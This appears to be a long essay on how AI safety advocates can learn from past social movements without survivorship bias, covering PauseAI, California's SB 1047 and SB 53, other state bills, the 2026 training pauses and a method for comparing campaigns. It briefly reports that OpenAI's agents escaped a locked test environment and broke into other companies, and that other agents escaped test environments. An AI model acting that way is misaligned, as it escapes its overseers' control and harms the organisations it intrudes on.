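The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground nuclear tests, but it stopped most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed people. American and Soviet negotiators had already failed to agree on the inspections that a ban on underground tests would require. If a full ban was out of reach in 1963, the protesters lost little when the partial ban satisfied the public. The treaty set their cause back only if a few more years of pressure would have produced a full ban, and if that ban would have been worth the additional fallout in the meantime.

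Similarly, according to Transformer, some AI safety advocates fear that companies use safety researchers' work for "safetywashing", reassuring the public while continuing to build more powerful models. A weak measure, such as a voluntary commitment, may have harmed the cause in this way if legislators dropped a stronger bill because of it, but it probably hasn't if no stronger bill had a chance.

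### Did warnings speed up the AI race?

Publicity about a technology's dangers can also advertise the technology, much as Eric Drexler's vision helped win funding for nanotechnology. Critics accuse AI safety advocates of doing something similar on a much larger scale.

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that people who warned about superhuman AI inspired others to build it. Peter Thiel donated to an institute founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Thiel met a founder of DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI risk, gave OpenAI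 $30 million. Until about 2022, AI companies recruited staff at conferences for effective altruists, with the organisers' encouragement.

Landau-Taylor says he warned two leaders of the movement in 2013 that their campaign might inspire people to speed up AI. Both accepted that it might, but neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. If he remembers the conversations correctly, his criticism doesn't rely on hindsight. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had already made the similar charge that some of the people warning of extinction were among the industry's biggest champions.

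The warnings influenced who founded and funded these companies, but others might have built similar systems anyway. Google had its own deep learning team by 2011, bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2017 published the design behind today's language models. However, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed its rivals to move faster, and OpenAI might not have existed if its founders had not been worried about AI. The warnings probably brought the race forward, but it is very hard to say by how much.

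The advocates in this story used insider tactics. They warned investors and engineers, who could respond by starting a company. Protesters who ask legislators to stop AI development are addressing people with different options, so this history is weaker evidence against public protest.

Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake to happen again with governments. He predicts that if advocates persuade Washington that AI is extremely powerful, the government will take over AI research for military purposes, as he says it has done with every important new technology for a century. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that this has begun, because the government came to believe the alarm and tried to seize the technology. Companies' boasts about their products could have had the same effect, so it is hard to blame the warnings alone.

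"Every" is too strong, and it looks like another case of remembering only the technologies that governments adopted. Since 2015, for example, Congress has stopped the FDA from considering trials that would use gene-edited human embryos to start a pregnancy. But advanced AI has much more obvious military uses than edited embryos do, so the prediction could still be right about AI.

Landau-Taylor's essay argues that delaying AI is useless because governments are getting less competent. Several readers on the forum LessWrong thought Landau-Taylor misunderstood why advocates want to slow AI down. They answered that most advocates want time for technical research on controlling AI, which accumulates even under a bad government. One added that most policy groups work on things like transparency and research funding, not a pause. Another argued that government attention would help safety more than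 development, because companies were already spending about $200 billion on development and only about $0.1 billion was going to safety.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted part of the criticism but thought slower development would at least give people time to learn from smaller accidents. These replies are arguments for slowing AI down. None shows that the early warnings did no harm, and some of the readers agreed that the warnings had done harm.

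### Would a mass movement hurt AI safety?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht warned that a mass movement would probably do more harm than good. He thinks it would soon make the wrong demands. Useful AI policy changes quickly, and a movement formed around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths. Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction, so supporters could not tell whether a new demand was an improvement. Larger causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies, could then take over the movement.

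Leicht also fears that organisers would damage the support that already exists. Politicians take public worry about AI seriously because they believe it is genuine. If funders pay to build a movement, opponents can call all of that worry manufactured, even the part that arose on its own. Whenever protesters behaved badly, opponents could also blame the researchers and policy experts who share their funders. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates who are clearly separate from them, but he doubts that AI groups could stay separate enough. Simpson and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. Leicht would rather see narrower groups, such as the youth organisation Encode, campaign on specific issues.

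Supporters of a movement reject parts of this. In Transformer, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says that many experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US argues that a pause is already popular and that his group's job is to turn that popularity into action while keeping the issue from becoming partisan.

The earlier campaigns offer some support to each side. The freeze movement's simple demand attracted millions of people but left the movement poorly prepared when the House of Representatives passed an empty version, much as Leicht would predict. But popular support can go unused, as it did for years in the American campaign for GM labels. So relying on existing support has a drawback too, and Leicht doesn't estimate how large it is.

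AI companies organised against regulation before there was a mass movement. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million, to back candidates who favour AI and oppose those who don't. Advocates' lobbying may have helped provoke it, but large protests can't have, because there hadn't been any.

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after reports that an activist had made a threat. Transformer reported that the activist was allegedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both responded with statements condemning violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. An unproven allegation about one person still raised doubts about AI activism in general, which is the kind of association Leicht had warned about two months earlier.

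That is evidence about press coverage, not public opinion. The surveys Transformer cites on attitudes to AI predate the lockdown, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. To measure that, a pollster would need to ask the same people the same questions before and after such an incident, and compare those who had heard of it with those who hadn't. The questions would need to cover AI regulation and the moderate groups as well as the protesters, since the experiments found different effects on each.

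Even a well-designed poll could miss the harm. Most voters may never hear about a single threat, but legislators and AI company staff almost certainly will, and one cancelled meeting wouldn't show up in a national survey. Violence can also fail without backfiring, as the bombings in Mexico did when they brought no restrictions on nanotechnology.

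## What do AI campaigns' own wins and losses show?

AI safety advocacy now has its own victories and defeats, so strategists can compare AI campaigns directly instead of relying on past campaigns about eggs and missiles. They could still fall into survivorship bias by remembering only the famous ones, so the list below includes every bill on the safety of advanced AI models that a US state legislature sent to its governor. It also includes every public call to halt AI development, slow it down or make a slowdown possible that gathered more than 1,000 signatures. As of early December 2026, there appear to be six such bills and at least three such calls.

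| Campaign | Demand | Main tactics | Companies' position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | Open letter | No leading developer agreed | No company paused |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, audits, a way to shut models down, lawsuits by the state | Lobbying and open letters | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it | The governor vetoed it |
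| California's SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Lobbying | Anthropic endorsed it and trade groups opposed it | The governor signed it |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Ban AI that far surpasses people until it is safe and the public agrees | Open letter | No leading developer endorsed it | No ban |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Safety plans and incident reports, and at first a bar on dangerous releases | Lobbying | Trade groups opposed it; OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version | The governor signed it after amendments |
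| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Safety plans and incident reports | Lobbying | Trade groups wanted one national standard | It became law |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | State schemes for independent safety assessors and AI auditors | Lobbying | Trade groups wanted one national standard | The governor signed both |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | US support for international tools to slow AI down | Letter from AI company staff | OpenAI endorsed it | No federal power to order a slowdown by the end of November |

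The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter drew more than 30,000 signatures. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Seven months after the letter, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. Anyone who credits the nuclear freeze movement with treaties signed many years later would have to give the letter some credit for the declaration. But ChatGPT had also alarmed governments, and the declaration did not stop anyone from training AI models.

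The list should also include petitions that few people remember. PauseAI, a federation of campaign groups that wants a global pause, collected thousands of signatures before a summit on AI in India in February 2026, but no pause followed. If that petition made the same demand as the group's other campaigns, all three calls for an outright halt on the list have failed.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for much less. Its signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, wanted the American government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. A day after the statement appeared, Nolan (2026) reported the number of signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and OpenAI itself said that the world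 would need to pace AI at some point, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

California's two main bills make the best comparison on the list because State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both and Governor Gavin Newsom decided on both. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued violators. Supporters ran a fairly public campaign, with letters from scientists, actors and AI company employees. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not they were used for risky purposes.

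Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report recommended that companies be more open about risk. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, roughly followed that recommendation. It covers "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage. Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the technology industry's lobbying weakened the law, which lost safety and liability provisions.

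Other states took a similar path. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill all left out the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as liability. New York's legislature at first kept one strong provision, a bar on releasing models that posed certain risks, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul accepted was much closer to California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None gives the state an easy way to stop a company from training a model.

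The record seems to favour modest demands, since the only one of the six listed bills that failed was the most demanding. That isn't strong evidence, because if one bill had failed at random, there would have been a one-in-six chance of it being the most demanding.

Company consent changed along with the demand. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only lukewarm approval after amendments but endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI came to support the RAISE Act. If companies lobby until a bill is weak enough to accept, their consent is partly a result of the weakening, so it can't be counted as a separate cause. The experts' report also came out between the two California bills. The change in the demand, the companies' consent or the report could have changed Newsom's mind, and comparing two bills can't show which did.

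Tactics are even harder to judge, because the campaigns on this list that made different demands also used different tactics. Campaigners who wanted a halt wrote open letters, and those who wanted disclosure lobbied legislators. Nobody held a mass protest for incident reporting, and no lobbyist got a bill halting AI as far as a governor. A strategist who concluded that lobbying works and letters don't would be overlooking that the lobbyists asked for much less.

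### Bills outside the list

A few AI bills that the rule leaves out, because they don't concern the safety of advanced models, help to separate modesty from consent.

In November 2026 Hochul vetoed a New York bill that would have made AI platforms display a notice that their output may be inaccurate. The bill failed even though it asked very little of AI companies. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and some other platforms already display such a notice. Legislators had passed the bill almost unanimously, after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against some of them. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Hochul gave constitutional reasons, as the lobbyists had, so it's unclear how much the lobbying mattered.

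Other governors signed bills that business groups opposed. Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, passed although the trade group CCIA had asked the governor for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In California, Newsom signed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* lists the state's labour federation as the bill's sponsor and the business group CalChamber as its leading opponent. These cases show that AI laws can pass without companies' consent. However, the California bill's supporters were unions, which have members in every district and money for elections, and AI safety groups have much less of both.

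Campaigners against data centres have gone further, winning measures that companies did not want. Hochul imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centres in 2026 and campaigned for re-election on it, though by late November she had not acted on the legislature's stricter one. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres that voters passed in the 2026 elections. A success rate would also require the number that voters rejected. These victories suggest that AI opponents can win a halt to projects that would be built nearby and visibly affect electricity and water. They are much weaker evidence of support for halting a training run in another state.

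### The bills that never reached a governor

Five of the six bills on the list became law, but this 83% success rate would mislead anyone planning a new bill because the list includes only bills that reached a governor's desk. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills of all kinds in 2025, and states enacted 131, or about 12%. A frontier safety bill may have better or worse odds than the average AI bill, but its sponsor's initial estimate should be much closer to 12% than to 83%.

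In 2026, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that, much like SB 53, would have required published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce it. Its demands were as modest as those of the bills that passed in California, New York and Illinois, so a strategist who studied only those states would overestimate how much modest demands help a bill pass.

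Signed laws don't always last, either. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, which would still have counted as a win in 2025. After xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it, but before any court had ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a version based on notices. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC complains that the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

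SB 1047 has moved the other way. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His advisers' recommendations, published on 18 November, would require independent testing at every stage, let the state order an emergency shutdown and allow it to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The cap goes beyond SB 1047. The proposals are still only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. But the 2024 campaign looks less of a failure than it did, perhaps because it left behind worked-out ideas that officials could use later.

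In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. This defensive win fits Baumgartner's finding that people who defend the status quo have the advantage. It was probably more valuable to AI safety advocates than any one state law, because the ban would have threatened all of them.

### What PauseAI says it has achieved

PauseAI began in 2023 as a Discord chat server. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, describe what it has done with less than $600,000 in total. It has groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month apply to volunteer. In February 2026 it held a conference at the European Parliament, which eight members attended. Its German group has briefed over 40 members of the national parliament, and 152 professors signed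 its statement calling for limits on AI.

The post is a fundraising appeal from PauseAI, which expected to run out of money in October 2026, so it presents the group's record favorably. It also mentions failures, including a team retreat that produced little. Local groups sometimes ended when one or two volunteers got busy or moved away. The figure of more than 15 countries includes only the groups that survived.

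Most of these results are activities, such as meetings held and emails sent, which matter only if they change what politicians do. Da Rui and Fournes' main evidence that they could comes from the Brussels conference, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. They conclude from this that politicians are waiting for organised voters. That may be right, but a politician who had no intention of acting could say the same thing out of politeness. Stronger evidence would be Bricmont, or someone like her, taking a political risk after voters had written in.

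PauseAI's best claim to have changed something comes from Britain. In August 2025 its British branch published a letter from 63 politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, because it had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller (2026), in *One Year of PauseAI UK*, notes the sequence but does not claim outright that the letter caused the change. The complaint was specific and Google then addressed it, but this is one change between two releases, and the institute's own staff or the press coverage may have had more to do with it than the letter did.

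Miller also reports that attendance at the group's protests has doubled roughly every seven months. Its biggest march, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, and he wanted the next to be at least twice as large. If attendance had kept doubling every seven months, the march on 21 November should have drawn about 700. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports "hundreds", which could mean 700 or another 300. PauseAI at first announced around 500 marchers for February. If that was right, the trend would predict about 1,200 in November, and "hundreds" would fall short.

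Even steady doubling might be too slow. Miller describes a scenario in which an AI disaster brings a million people to a march in Westminster. A reader of the *One Year of PauseAI UK* post calculated that the trend alone would produce about 10,000 marchers by early 2029, so the disaster would have to increase turnout a hundredfold.

The February march was also a coalition, with half of the marchers coming through Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's present harms. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who came because of those harms ended up supporting a pause. But a founding director of PauseAI's Australian group said that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The group's size therefore overstates how many people share its main worry.

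PauseAI's British branch has also begun to make smaller requests, including an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the AI Security Institute learn of novel AI-assisted attacks. If it wins the amendment but makes no progress on a pause, the comparison will be more informative than anything listed above, because the same people will have made both demands.

### Social Change Lab's assessment

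A year earlier, protest researchers had been less optimistic about the field as a whole. *AI is on the march* (2025), by Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel of Social Change Lab, found that civil society's response to AI was small, concentrated in the Global North, and split between people worried about immediate harms and people worried about extinction. They estimated that less than 0.1% of global AI funding reaches civic safety initiatives.

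That figure shows how outmatched the campaigners are, but most of the money it compares with theirs pays for chips and buildings. It can't show what campaigners would achieve with more money, and animal campaigners' experience with chickens suggests that money doesn't make up for a demand that is expensive to meet.

In a 2025 article for the magazine Waging Nonviolence, the lab described the movement's victories as scattered and local. Its example is Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The article says activists rallied around his case and forced cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020. Even people who study movements professionally can credit a victory to the wrong cause when the explanation seems plausible. Williams's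 case may have helped later bans, such as the one in Portland, Oregon.

The movement now looks less divided than the lab described. Besides the London coalition, the "Freeze AI Now" walkout of October 2026 brought in consumer, environmental and youth groups. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that the protest, which included a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, called for both a freeze and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. Congress could meet the second demand without meeting the first, much as the House did with the nuclear freeze.

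### Who can claim the training pauses of 2026?

In 2026 AI companies did some of what the 2023 letter asked for. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

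Judging by the dates, the breach is more likely than the letter to have caused the pause. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after the breach was disclosed, so the breach may explain both the pause and some of the signatures. The letter and the pause would then look connected even if neither affected the other. The 2023 letter had many times more signatures, but no incident prompted it and no company paused.

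Campaigners might still have influenced how OpenAI reacted. The company could have fixed the test environment and carried on training, but years of public argument about pausing may have made stopping seem the natural response. Some of its senior researchers had taken AI risk seriously long before the breach. The campaigners' influence is plausible, but it would seem just as plausible if they had changed nothing. The same lack of evidence weakens the charge that their warnings sped up the race.

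Anthropic's case is less tied to a single event. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous development, and to stop companies from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Public pressure may have contributed, since a company that expects regulation has reason to help write it, but the poll can't separate fear of AI from anger about electricity bills.

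PauseAI wants a binding international treaty, which neither pause provided. Each company chose when to stop and can choose when to resume, and its rivals could keep training while it paused. Campaigners who claimed the pauses as victories would be lowering their standard for success after the fact.

The companies may hold better evidence. White House memos showed that Reagan's staff were worried about the freeze movement when they changed his language, and lawsuits exposed what tobacco companies knew. OpenAI's internal messages from July 2026 could show whether anyone involved in the decision to stop training mentioned protesters, the employees' letter or the prospect of new laws, or only the agents that had escaped.

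## How can a strategist learn from past movements without this bias?

AI safety advocates will have to make their next decisions before anyone settles who deserves credit for the training pauses of 2026, and in the meantime they will keep borrowing from older movements. They can reduce survivorship bias by deciding which past campaigns to compare before they look up how each one ended.

Two researchers have worked out parts of the method. Jamie Harris of the Sentience Institute, which studies how societies extend moral concern to new groups such as farmed animals, published rules for choosing and comparing past movements. Charlie Harrison, who estimated the influence of protests against nuclear weapons and GM crops, designed a framework for choosing analogies to AI.

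### State the decision and define success

History is most useful for choosing between two things that somebody could do next year. The current dispute over whether AI safety needs a mass movement is too broad for that, because campaigns from almost any century could bear on it. Leicht advises against building one, while Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

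Suppose instead that a small group wants a state law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models before release, and can afford either a year of public marches or two lobbyists. The group's strategist now knows to look for campaigns that asked a legislature to impose safety tests on an industry.

She also has to define success before she looks at any results. In *Movement Analysis on the Fly*, Meyer (2021) uses the Women's March of January 2017 to show how hard this can be. More than 650 groups with different goals took part, united by opposition to Donald Trump, who remained president after the march. Later that year the Senate failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law that many of the same activists had defended. By Gamson's measure of new advantages they had not won, even though they had kept the law they wanted to keep.

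In the example, success could mean that compulsory independent testing becomes law within three years. A law that only made companies publish safety plans would be a partial success, and a law that stopped the state from regulating AI would be a setback. The strategist should judge every past campaign by the same grades and the same three-year limit.

### List the campaigns before looking up the results

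Next she draws up a comparison set of past campaigns similar enough to inform the present one, and settles it before looking at how they ended. She needs a written rule for choosing them, such as "every American campaign since 1970 that asked a state legislature to make an industry pay for independent safety tests". She then includes every campaign that fits, or a random sample if there are too many. Registers of lobbyists and lists of bills introduced are better sources than histories, because historians usually knew how the campaigns ended before they started writing.

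The strategist will already know how some of the campaigns ended, so she has to follow her rule for choosing cases even when it excludes a famous victory. Social Change Lab similarly writes down how it will analyse its experiments and polls before it collects any results. If she keeps a dated copy of her rule and her definition of success, colleagues can check that neither changed later.

*The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) proposes including a failure on the list only if success was possible. For example, a campaign that asked a city council for something only Congress could grant is little evidence about whether marches work. *Appendix F*, the methods appendix to a later study, points out that the rule suits theories that sort cases into types better than theories about probabilities, and claims about tactics are usually about probabilities. The rule is also easy to abuse,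 since almost any lost campaign looks impossible afterwards. The strategist should therefore judge possibility only by what people could have known at the start, such as whether the legislature had the legal power to act.

### Search for failures that left little trace

Even a good rule will miss campaigns that nobody recorded. For example, Özden said in a reply to a reader of *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements* that the founders of Extinction Rebellion had tried very similar campaigns a year before its launch, without much success. Anyone who counts only from the launch will see one attempt that grew rapidly and miss the earlier ones.

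A strategist can look for missing failures by asking successful organisers what they tried before. Funders' grant records and lists of withdrawn bills may also help. Two people searching separately can estimate how many campaigns they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 campaigns, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second searcher found half of the first one's campaigns, so she probably found about half of all campaigns, which would make the total about 30. Together they found 25, so about five would be missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because campaigns that left no records are hard for both searchers to find.

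Successes can also be overlooked. One of Harrison's readers pointed out that when protesters stop a technology early, people later assume it was doomed anyway. Harrison mentions the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that over 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups lobbied against. The American government spent more than $1 billion on it before the Senate cut its funding in 1971. Harrison left it out of his main cases partly because technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than the lobbying.

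The Sentience Institute is weakest at this step. Harris relies mostly on historians and social scientists, which is much quicker than doing original research, and he treats the availability of evidence as one reason to choose a case. Both practices favour movements that left good records.

### Match the target, the demand and the opponents

Activists often choose the most inspiring precedent over the closest one. Meyer gives the example of Occupy Wall Street, which camped in New York in 2011 to protest inequality. Its activists were inspired by the crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square, who were trying to remove an authoritarian ruler and waiting for the army to turn on him. Protesters in Madison, Wisconsin, and in Tel Aviv had aims and circumstances much more like Occupy's, but they received very little attention.

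Harris tries to avoid survivorship bias by asking nine questions about each movement. The table lists four of them with his examples, and the last column gives debatable answers for AI safety advocacy.

| Question | Contrasting examples | AI safety advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Do the people meant to benefit lead the movement, or do allies? | Black Americans led the civil rights movement; allies lead the anti-abortion movement | Everyone is meant to benefit, but few people feel harmed yet |
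| Does it want something new, or to keep or restore an earlier state? | Children's rights; anti-abortion | A testing law would be new, while resisting a federal ban on state laws defends what exists |
| How much is the harmful practice part of daily life? | Buying goods that are not Fair Trade; the death penalty | Many people use AI every day, though few see a model being trained |
| Does it seek control of a particular place? | Irish nationalism; gay rights | Usually not, except in disputes over data centres |

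For these reasons the institute gave low priority to the American civil rights movement, the gay rights movement and Indian independence, three of the precedents that advocates like best. Harris admits that weighing the questions against one another is subjective.

He designed his list with animals in mind, and none of its nine questions concerns the strength of the opponents or the cost of the demand. Those two factors explain much of the difference in outcomes between tobacco and guns, and between eggs and chicken meat. Harrison's framework covers the opponents better. He grades each technology by how closely the forces driving its development and people's reasons for wanting to restrain it resemble those for AI.

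Harrison used the framework to answer Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who argued in *The Coming Wave* that technologies as widely useful as AI, such as electricity and the printing press, nearly always spread. Harrison replied that individual tinkerers had developed most of those technologies, whereas a handful of very rich companies are building AI during a contest between the United States and China. Electricity may therefore be a poor guide to whether anyone can restrain AI, even if the two are similar as technologies.

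Some cases resemble AI advocacy in only one respect. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test equipment in northern Sweden for an experiment in reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, objected in an open letter, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put the test on hold. Harrison estimated that such opposition raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points, one of his largest figures. The critics feared an uncertain catastrophe, as AI campaigners do. But a university is probably more sensitive to public pressure than a company that has already invested billions, so the case is weak evidence about AI companies.

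Harrison deliberately didn't match groups on their tactics or allies, because protesters choose those. This was right, because a strategist who wants to know whether marches work needs to compare campaigns that marched with campaigns that didn't, against similar opponents. But the same two criteria would also have led him to nanotechnology and to GM crops in the United States, which he left out because he was looking for examples of restraint.

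The best match also depends on the question. Harrison (charlieh943), commenting on *Go Mobilize?*, said that GM protesters were a useful comparison for some purposes but not for judging how well informed AI protesters are. For that he suggested the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, because Manhattan Project veterans founded it and many AI protesters are AI researchers.

### Estimate the counterfactual effect

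For each campaign on the list, the strategist then estimates how likely the result would have been without it. Harris reviews ways of doing this in *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?* (2019) and is not very optimistic about any of them. Historians have argued for a century about the causes of the First World War without agreeing on which mattered most.

Comparing similar places is one of the better methods. Sarah Soule and Susan Olzak studied the years 1972 to 1982, comparing American states that ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of sex equality, with states that did not. They concluded that powerful allies may have mattered little unless campaigning organisations were also present. Records of the options officials considered can also help, since they may show what the officials would have done without the movement.

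Often an outcome has several causes that would each have been enough to produce it. Meyer thinks this was true, at least in retrospect, of the failure to repeal the Affordable Care Act. Activists flooded Republican legislators with calls, but the repeal bill was also badly drafted, Republicans disagreed about a replacement, and only 17% of Americans supported the plan before the House was due to vote. The activists also contributed to some of those problems by drawing attention to them. A reasonable estimate of the activists' effect is therefore a wide range that includes small effects.

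Knowing the outcome can bias the estimate, because people tend to believe afterwards that they would have predicted it. A review of 122 studies found that this hindsight bias was fairly small on average, but being aware of it doesn't reliably prevent it. Finding out what informed people predicted at the time helps.

### Update by the right amount

All the numbers in this example are invented. Eighty per cent of campaigns use a tactic. The strategist thinks there is a 30% chance that the tactic raises a campaign's probability of winning from 10% to 20%, and a 70% chance that it makes no difference.

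To update, she estimates how probable the new evidence would be in each case and divides one probability by the other to get the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves her belief unchanged, and a ratio further from 1 changes it more.

| Evidence | Probability if the tactic works | Probability if it makes no difference | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A winner, picked because it won, used the tactic | 89% | 80% | 1.11 | about 32% |
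| A campaign that used the tactic, picked without regard to its result, failed | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | about 28% |
| In a pair picked in advance, the user won and the non-user lost | 18% | 9% | 2 | about 46% |

If the tactic works, then in every 100 campaigns the 80 that use it produce 16 wins and the other 20 produce 2. So 16 of the 18 winners used it, which is the 89% in the top row. If the tactic makes no difference, 8 of 10 winners used it. Most winners used it either way, so finding one that did is almost no evidence that it works.

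The last column is easiest to calculate with odds. A 30% belief is odds of 3 to 7. The pair doubles the 3, which gives odds of 6 to 7, or 6 chances in 13, about 46%.

The pair changes the strategist's belief only because the campaign that used the tactic won. The other campaign had a 90% chance of losing whether or not the tactic works, so its loss is no evidence either way. In practice, nobody knows in advance that a campaign without the tactic has a 10% chance of winning, and campaigns that didn't use the tactic are the best evidence for that figure. Most pairs will also be less informative. The most likely result is that both campaigns lose, which lowers her belief to about 28%.

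How she chose the case can matter more than the case itself. If she went looking for a winner that had used the tactic, she was almost certain to find one whether or not the tactic works, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and her belief should stay at about 30%. The same applies when campaigners cite the movement that best fits their strategy. A winner that used the tactic is stronger evidence when the tactic is rare. If only 20% of campaigns used it, learning that one winner, picked only because it won, had used it would raise her belief to about 42%.

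Ten cases still wouldn't settle the question. If she followed ten groups that used the tactic, chosen without regard to their results, her belief would rise to about 40% if two won and fall to about 23% if one won. She may have to choose between marches and lobbyists with that much doubt, and she could reasonably decide based on the cost of each.

### Combining many cases

Harris reached a similar view without doing the calculations. After his review, he gave much less weight to single historical cases and more to patterns that recur across movements. In his strongest example, from Gamson's study of American groups, 6% of the groups that wanted to displace their opponent won new advantages, compared with 68% of the others. He expects a gap that large to appear in other movements, though he would like data from other countries.

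Harris's *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (2021) looks for such patterns in the institute's own five case studies and several by other researchers. The five cover British antislavery and the movements concerned with abortion, the death penalty, prisoners' rights and fair trade. They include disappointments such as the American prisoners' rights movement, which won small improvements in conditions while the number of prisoners kept growing. Harris scored the movements on 43 measures, including their success and the share of resources they spent on each tactic.

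The more successful movements spent less on campaigns against companies and more on education. He also found weak evidence that laws are harder to pass when an issue gets a lot of attention. Companies gave in more readily when a product made up a small part of their profits, which fits the difference between eggs and chicken meat. Movements did better when respected professionals called for change before the wider public joined in. Members of Parliament led Britain's early campaign against the slave trade, while the later American Anti-Slavery Society began with mass recruitment, grew quickly and won little until it changed its approach. But American abolitionists also faced slaveholders who controlled whole state governments, so the order of tactics may not explain the difference.

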